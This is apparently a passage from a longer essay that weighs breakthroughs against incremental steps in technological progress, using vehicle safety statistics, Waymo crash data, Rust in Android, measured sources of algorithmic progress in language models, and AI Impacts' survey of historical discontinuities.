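The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has estimated the contribution of each car safety device by comparing deaths in vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers added it. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, combined these results with records of fatal crashes and concluded that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the US from 1960 to 2012.

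| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share | Share in 2012 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | 56% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% | 9% |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7% | 11% |
| Better door locks | 42,135 | 7% | 4% |
| Safer dashboards and interior padding | 34,477 | 6% | 5% |
| Side protection, including air bags | 32,288 | 5% | 5% |
| Better brakes | 18,350 | 3% | 2% |
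| Child seats | 9,891 | 2% | 1% |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1% | 5% |
| Others | 17,630 | 3% | 2% |

By this count, seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved. An earlier version of the study, covering the years up to 2002, reached the same conclusion, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mineta Announces Study* (2005).

The exact share depends on the order in which the devices are counted. Kahane gives the example of 1,000 drivers who would have died in a certain kind of head-on crash in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Seat belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut those by 25.3%, to 381. In this order, which is also the historical one, belts save 369 of the 619 lives, or 60%. Belts would save only 276 lives, or 45%, if they were counted last and each device still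 prevented the same fraction of the remaining deaths. Their share of the total logarithmic reduction in deaths, which does not depend on the order under this assumption, is 56%.

NHTSA's official figures in effect count belts last. The agency estimates that 12,174 more people would have died in 2012 if nobody had worn a belt and the cars had otherwise stayed the same. That is 44% of Kahane's total for that year, so "more than half" is true by Kahane's method but not by every reasonable one. Belts are still far ahead of any other device.

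The seat belt is hard to classify as either a small step or a breakthrough. It did not change how cars work, but it was a new way of protecting the people inside, and engineers later refined it with shoulder straps and devices that tighten the belt in a crash. Kahane's figure covers all these versions together, so it doesn't show how much was due to the original idea and how much to the refinements.

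The number of lives that safety devices saved each year rose most between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to 11,292, although the technology hardly changed. It rose mainly because states passed laws requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars. Like many Cornish mines before they bought Watt's engine, drivers had lagged well behind the best available practice.

The totals also favour older devices, which have had more time to save lives. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, accounts for only 1% of the lives saved since 1960. It accounted for 5% of the lives saved in 2012 alone, although only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it. NHTSA's later announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, gives a larger total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, but doesn't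 divide it among devices.

Kahane's index of vehicle risk improved almost every year, and faster from the mid-1980s, but a smooth trend like this can include large, sudden advances. Old cars stay on the road for many years, so even a sudden advance in new cars affects the national figures gradually, as the slow spread of stability control shows.

Better vehicles also produced only about half of the improvement in road safety. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology cut the risk by 56% and that everything else cut it by 57%, so each accounts for about half of the decline on a log scale. "Everything else" includes better roads, less drunk driving, faster emergency care and the ageing of the baby boomers, who were dangerous drivers when young. Seat belts therefore produced roughly a quarter of the improvement.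 This estimate assumes that people would have behaved the same without the safer vehicles. Kahane points out that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

### Driverless cars

Safety devices mostly help people survive drivers' mistakes. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, replaces the driver. This could be a breakthrough in road safety because it could prevent crashes that seat belts can't, such as those caused by drunk drivers running red lights.

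Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they were in 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, drawn from crash reports it must file with the government.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is about as large as the fall in deaths per mile from 1960 to 2012. The comparison is loose because injury crashes and deaths are different measures, but it suggests a discontinuity of several decades for the miles that Waymo drives. The Waymo miles behind the 82% figure total only about 0.01% of the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, so the effect on national road deaths is tiny.

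The comparison seems fairly sound. Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records for the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figures leave out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths.

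Outside researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found something similar. They looked only at crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, over about 50 million miles. Results varied by city. IIHS found a 35% reduction in crashes in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

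Automatic emergency braking cannot by itself explain how much less often Waymo's cars crash than the average car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the figures mainly show that such braking works. They object that Waymo is comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. By Waymo's account, emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, but these are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest gains came at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with cars from 2018 to 2021, and found 90% fewer injury claims.

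Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects for a different reason. He says combined figures like these can serve as public relations and make unusual failures seem less important. A low average could hide a new kind of crash that human drivers would have avoided. Investigators would need to study such crashes one by one, as they do in aviation.

### Memory errors in Android

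Much of Android's code is in C and C++, languages that leave programmers to manage memory themselves. If a program sets aside room for ten characters and then writes eleven, the last one overwrites whatever is stored next to them. An attacker who finds an error like this can sometimes choose what it overwrites and take control of the phone.

For decades, developers found and patched these errors one at a time. They also built tools to search for them, and defences to limit the damage from the ones they missed. Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android's security, writes that these layers were essential but never gave enough assurance. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives 70% as the industry's usual share of vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit) caused by memory errors. Android was above that level from 2019 to 2021. A patch removes one error, but programmers keep adding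 others as they write new code. The ground-proximity alarm was more useful in this respect, because it also warned crews about mountains that no crew had yet come close to hitting.

Some programming languages prevent most memory errors automatically. Java has done so since the 1990s, but it gives programmers too little control over the hardware for the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust, a newer language, offers that control. Its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Rust programs also check, as they run, that they stay within the memory they have set aside.

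Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, because memory errors were getting more expensive to manage, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why*. Android's memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, and dropped below 20% in 2025.

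This is a fall of at least 26% a year, compared with about 7% a year for the risk of flying. The team achieved this without rewriting the old code. Vulnerabilities in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so most of the benefit comes from adding fewer in new code.

Rust was a breakthrough that Google adopted in small steps. By 2022, about 21% of new code in Android's lower layers was in Rust, and Google (2022) had found no memory vulnerabilities in it. By 2025, Android had about five million lines of Rust, and the team had found one such vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++ in the past. One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But luck alone can't explain such a difference, because even if five vulnerabilities were typical for that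 much code, the rate would still be a thousand times lower.

Vander Stoep reports that Rust sped up development at Google, although better security usually slows developers down. Programmers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and had to undo medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Programmers may choose Rust for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference, though he compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers.

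The one error in the Rust code also shows that the older defences were still useful. It would have let a program write past the end of its memory, but Android's memory manager puts empty guard areas around large blocks, and these would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it. The team investigated the error much as aviation investigators would a near miss. They found that their crash reports had not shown what went wrong, so they corrected the reports and began writing new training on the parts of Rust where programmers can bypass some of its checks.

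### Facing an opponent

Unlike the mountains that aircraft alarms warn about, attackers respond to safety measures by searching for whatever vulnerabilities remain. In Android, 223 memory errors made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019, which implies about 70 of other kinds. In 2024, just under 50 memory errors made up 24%, which implies about 150 of other kinds. The total therefore fell by only about 30%, while vulnerabilities that Rust does little to prevent roughly doubled. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they don't prove that attackers changed their methods. Android grew in those years, and security researchers may have looked harder for other problems once memory errors became scarce.

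Memory errors also give attackers unusual power, so replacing them with other kinds of error may still be an improvement. But a count of vulnerabilities is a worse measure of safety than a count of deaths. A road safety device that prevents a tenth of deaths is worth having whatever other devices do. If a phone has ten vulnerabilities and any one of them lets an attacker in, fixing nine may only make the attacker search for longer.

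Small improvements help more when an attack needs several vulnerabilities at once. Vander Stoep notes that attackers often chain memory errors to get past other defences. If an attack needs one vulnerability in each of three layers, and the chances of finding them are independent, halving each chance makes the attack one-eighth as likely to succeed. In practice the layers are rarely independent, because the same kind of error can weaken all of them. A language that prevents that kind of error has its greatest advantage over separate patches in these cases.

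## Language models

Greenblatt's main example of a field that advances through small, combinable improvements was AI. Researchers have since measured where some of its gains came from, mostly in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

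Models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them, and partly because better methods achieve more with the same computation. Researchers measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match an older method. A method that predicts text equally well with a tenth of the arithmetic operations has a gain of 10. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate comes from the overall trend, so it doesn't identify the methods responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify them by training small models with and without particular innovations.

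### The Transformer and the changes around it

Before 2017 the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, can use any earlier token directly. This was a new working principle, so it counts as a breakthrough.

Gundlach and colleagues first tested smaller changes by taking a small modern Transformer, putting back the older version of one component at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed. The biggest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a manageable range. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network as it learns, gave a factor of 1.67. A new way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and the other changes gave less than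 1.2 each.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The small changes helped about equally at every size, but the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with size. In both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error shrinks in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the amount of computation and *a* is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with *C* operations, an LSTM therefore needs operations proportional to *C* raised to 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's gain is the ratio of the LSTM's operations to its own, so it grows as *C* raised to 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

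The last change was a correction to how developers divided computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised them to use most of any increase in computation for larger models. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, and extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the amount used to train a notable model in 2023.

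| Change | Gain | Log share | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% | Breakthrough |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 times | 16% | Incremental |
| Small changes to the Transformer | 2.6 times | 12% | Incremental |
| **Total** | **3,360 times** | **100%** | |

Gundlach and colleagues group the first two rows together because both gains depend on scale, and attribute 88% of the total to them. But the better balance didn't change the Transformer's working principle, so it was an incremental step by the definitions used for the other technologies. Under those definitions, the breakthrough accounts for 72% of the total and incremental steps for 28%.

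Even the 12% for small changes comes mostly from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. They didn't test this change, but took its gain of about 2 times from other studies. The later components that they did test gave a combined gain of only 1.33 times, less than 4% of the total on a log scale.

### Whether small improvements multiply

If their separate effects multiplied, four of the tested changes would have given a combined gain of 3.55 times. Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once and measured a combined gain of 1.33 times. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate effects gives a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times at the small scale of these tests.

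They suggest that components work best with others of the same generation. A modern car with a Model T's engine might run worse than the original Model T, so testing the engine this way would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Likewise, putting one old component into a modern Transformer makes that component look worse than it was when used with other components of its time.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because curves fitted to many training runs give a figure of 1.33 while individual runs give 2.7. Both are below 3.55, which counts against Greenblatt's claim that the gains mostly multiply, at least for changes inside the network. The improvements still helped when combined, but multiplying their separately measured gains would have overestimated the total.

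### How far to trust the 72%

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Estimating the gain at a 2023 budget means extrapolating to roughly 100,000 times more computation. If the curves still have to fit the small-scale experiments, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. On a logarithmic scale, the 2.6 for small changes would be about 15% of the lower total and 9% of the higher one, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

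Ho's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if all of it came from small steps that Gundlach and colleagues missed, the Transformer would account for 59% of the total gain on a log scale.

The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain version and left out later ones, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning at large scale might have narrowed the gap. Hardly anyone tried to scale up LSTMs after the Transformer arrived, much as refiners stopped improving a cracking process once they had a better one. We therefore don't know how much small steps could have improved the LSTM.

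The Transformer also combined earlier parts. Researchers added attention, which looks back at earlier tokens, to translation networks in 2014. Residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, followed in 2015, and layer normalisation in 2016. The plain LSTM in the comparison has none of these, so the Transformer's gain over it includes the effects of all three. Counting each part as a separate step would give a smaller breakthrough, as with the workshop's notebooks in the cost example.

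A bigger problem is that the Transformer's full gain wasn't available in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of that year, and it grew as developers trained larger models. Unlike the later gains from fluid cracking, this growth didn't depend on refinements to the design. But developers had to be able to train networks that large, and some of the small changes helped them do so. Moving the normalisation step, for instance, made training more stable, a benefit that a count of operations hardly captures. So the small steps probably contributed more than 28%, in the sense that much of the 352-fold gain would have been out of reach without them.

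The growing gain also creates a new version of the starting-date problem. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design. Their methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2.

Finally, Gundlach and colleagues didn't run any experiments on training data. Their study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that this training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

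### The NanoGPT speed contest

In a public contest that began in May 2024, volunteers compete to train a language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time. The model is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and everyone must use the same text and the same eight chips. The training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, a 33-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The average step therefore made training only about 4% faster.

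The contributors changed the architecture, the optimizer and the code that runs on the chips, a mix close to Greenblatt's description of the field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese models, adopted Muon, an optimizer from the contest.

The 33-fold speed-up is much larger than the compute-equivalent gain of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small changes, but the speed-up measures training time rather than compute. Faster code can halve training time without removing any operations, so it has no compute-equivalent gain. The contestants also tuned everything to one small model and one target, and some of those gains may not carry over to other models. A breakthrough that helps only at larger scale would not improve results in this contest. Like the records for chess and air safety, the contest's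 record starts late, seven years after the Transformer.

Small steps were fairly cheap. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% of improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or about 16 hours. At that rate, the full 33-fold speed-up would have taken one person about three years. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

### Better training data

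Greenblatt's list began with training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested it in September 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how they took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different texts can't be compared fairly by their error in predicting one of those texts.

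At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times and better recipes gave 3.7 times. Patel and Han report 3.24 times more gain from data, the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, data contributed about twice as much as recipes (66% of the combined gain, compared with 34%).

The improvement in data looks incremental. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were starting from scrapes of the whole internet, extracting the text more cleanly and training programs to predict which pages would make a model better. The models still learned by predicting the next token.

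This is the best evidence for small steps in AI, and it is consistent with the finding about the Transformer. Patel and Han measured progress after that breakthrough, because their 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer. Even if the 3,360 were multiplied by their whole twelvefold gain from data, the Transformer's log share would still be 55%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests a similar combination, in which most software progress comes from better data and from scaling up a handful of changes that work better at larger scale.

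Patel and Han also report that the gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their figures for computation fit this less well. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 predicts a total gain of 44 times, but they measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is about a third of the prediction, as it was for the modern Transformer and the LSTM.

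They caution that clean data may matter less for the largest models, because small models like theirs have little capacity and suffer more from bad text. They also think that recipe changes helped mostly by keeping huge training runs from breaking down, which the experiment couldn't measure. Nearly all of these collections draw on the same stock of web pages, which researchers can filter only so many times. Greenblatt, commenting on the results, pointed out that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing them.

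### Faster progress in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to the one behind the original ChatGPT. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which here was OpenAI's own code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

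Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is about seven times as fast, so nine months at that rate lowers the loss more than five years at the old one.

Such a sharp bend could have occurred without a breakthrough. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong, proposes a more specific explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, many ordinary improvements may have appeared in the curve together when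 the company succeeded in training a larger model.

The slow part of the curve is also misleading. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains. Kaplan (2026) raises the same drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect comparisons between models from before and after the change but wouldn't explain a bend in 2026.

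### Can AI systems find the next improvements?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now also search for better training methods. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the speed contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. In a test by METR, six models could each spend up to $10,000 on the main contest, starting from an entry that people had already optimized heavily. The best two made training 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people would have charged about $2,500 to $3,750 for gains of that size.

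*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, and the best result reached 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

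In another test, which left the agents even more freedom, researchers gave them six days, thousands of dollars and the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor data.

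These tests suggest that, through the autumn of 2026, agents were better at refining a method against a clear score than at finding a new method. Epoch AI's test set a demanding standard, though, because it compared the agents with one human idea that had already succeeded, and most human ideas fail too.

The division of labour between people and AI at OpenAI was already changing by then. Its pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…*, 2026). One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started working well only after Codex suggested a modification.

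## How often progress jumps: surveys of many technologies

The technologies discussed so far were chosen because they left good records or because someone had argued about them, so they can't show how common large jumps are in general. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The rate depends on the reference class, and researchers who have looked for a base rate have chosen very different reference classes.

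### Measuring a jump in years

The most detailed survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know how likely AI was to improve abruptly. For each trend, its researchers fitted a straight or exponential line to the earlier records, then calculated how many years ahead of that line each new record was. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and an invention adds 200 units five years after the last record, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

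The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth more than 10 years of earlier progress and large if it was worth more than 100. They also made a subjective judgment about whether each one was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-defined trend.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that conventional explosives went from a rating of about 0.5 to about 2 in roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a rating of about 4,500. Those another 11 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of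 progress at the old pace.

The figure depends heavily on how the trend is fitted to the earlier points. Leaving out early gunpowder makes the jump smaller, though still more than 3,000 years. Fitting a straight line rather than an exponential curve to the rounded figures would make it about three million years.

Log share doesn't require a trend line, but it does depend on the end date. From gunpowder to 1945, the nuclear jump accounts for 85% of the improvement. By 1960, though, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, as Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In a record that runs to 1960, the jump's log share is 48% and that of the later improvements is 44%. (Those weren't all small steps, since they include the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion.)

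### The ten clearest jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. The smooth chess trend had none. Ten events produced all the large, robust discontinuities. The last column of the table below shows whether the working principle changed in each event.

| Event | Trend | Years of progress | New working principle? |
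|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Arguably |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | No |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | No |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | 227 | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes |
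| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | Arguably |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Yes |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | No |

At most six of the ten discontinuities were breakthroughs. The second telegraph cable repeated the first, which had failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and on many measures remained the largest ever built for four decades, but it lost money for years. The Germans who built the Paris Gun seem to have traded accuracy and destructive power for range because they wanted to frighten Parisians. Some breakthroughs also hardly show up as jumps. For example, Stockfish's neural network was worth about a year and a half of ordinary progress. How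 often discontinuities occur is therefore only a rough guide to how often breakthroughs do.

Small steps can even produce a discontinuity. The aircraft that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, but aircraft had been getting faster for years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that crossing the ocean at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. No aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until much later, so the first crossing added 16 years of speed improvements to the record at once.

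Much the same happened with missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Anyone following rockets could have predicted that the speed record would jump once a rocket could fly that far.

On average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a log scale. In trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38%. They made up 1.4% of new data points, so each contributed roughly ten times as much as a typical new record. The remaining 84% on the log scale did not all come from small steps, because it includes moderate jumps and large ones that were not clear enough to count as robust.

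### Why these figures could be too high or too low

AI Impacts chose its trends by looking for inventions that might have caused a jump, and in 2015 it offered a bounty for suggestions. Because the sample was not random, its researchers describe the 32% as something like an upper bound for technological trends in general. The same applies to the 14%, since trends without a jump lower that average.

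Counting only the jump itself creates an opposite bias. A breakthrough can also make a trend steeper, so that much of its contribution comes later, in steps that look ordinary. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23.2 in 1974, and physicists thought their theory ruled out anything much above 30. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that worked at 35 kelvin. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 the next year.

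According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58 kelvin gained in 1987 would have taken about 141 years, so the jump counts as a 140-year discontinuity. After that, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At the new rate, the same gain would have been only nine years early, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

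By 1993 another ceramic of this kind had reached 133 kelvin. On a log scale, the 1987 jump accounts for 28% of the improvement since 1911. The improvement after 1974, nearly all of which came from the new ceramics, accounts for 51%, so counting only the jump leaves out almost half of what the breakthrough made possible.

The faster progress didn't last at normal pressure. The record there rose by 14 kelvin a year from 1986 to 1993, then did not rise for more than three decades. The figure of 5.7 comes from a series that runs to 2015 and includes a compound of hydrogen and sulphur that needs enormous pressure to superconduct at its record temperature.

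Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, finally raised the ambient-pressure record to 151 kelvin, using the same material that had set it in 1993. This material superconducts at higher temperatures under pressure. They squeezed a crystal to almost 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly released the pressure, and the crystal kept much of the improvement. But the gain is fragile. The highest temperature at which one sample superconducted fell from 147 kelvin to 143 after they warmed it to room temperature.

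Mokyr's account predicts both the burst and the plateau, because a new kind of material raised the limit and researchers then approached it. A survey that measured a single rate of progress after 1986 would show neither.

### How the choice of metric decides the result

The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for a short message, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. The jump of 2,085 years is for a message of 140 characters, and there was no jump for a long letter.

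The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* also depends on the choice of curve. AI Impacts compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest ships, which had been growing faster and faster. Fitting an accelerating curve to them instead of an exponential one reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years.

Even nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than conventional explosives at first. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 gives a figure of $111,000 a ton. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing and the rest of a conventional bomb. Nuclear explosives probably became much cheaper later, since an American plan from 2013 implies a cost of about $400 a ton.

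*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) proposes that progress is smoother on measures people care about because they have already searched hard for small improvements. But it adds that one plane can deliver a nuclear bomb, while equivalent conventional explosives would take a whole fleet, so the cost of destroying a target may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

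The wider survey gives her guess some support. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, that are good to have but aren't its main purpose. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its main job had no large discontinuities. But six is a small sample, and some of the difference could come from which features people thought to suggest.

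Penicillin is a good test because few discoveries are more famous. US companies began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944. AI Impacts looked at its effect on syphilis in the US and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in deaths or cases. Deaths fell by 98%, but gradually, and the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

*Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace 2015) reports that the older drugs, despite their poor reputation, already worked for about 90% of the patients who took the full course. But the main one was an arsenic compound that required weeks of dangerous injections, and about three-quarters of patients stopped before they had received enough to cure them. With penicillin, almost everyone finished. If both treatments cured 90% of those who completed them, the share of all patients cured would have risen from about 23% to about 90%. Grace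 thinks such a gain might be worth 30 or more years of earlier progress, but she couldn't find the data to check. Penicillin may therefore have greatly raised the cure rate among patients offered treatment, even though it didn't do so among those who completed it.

Some critics conclude from cases like these that such surveys are close to useless. One commenter on LessWrong objected that a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can make nearly any development look continuous. The commenter preferred to ask whether the development was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, such as the Japanese or the Aztecs when European ships arrived. Another commenter argued that no trend line for explosives could have predicted nuclear weapons, but measurements of atomic masses could have shown how much energy was available.

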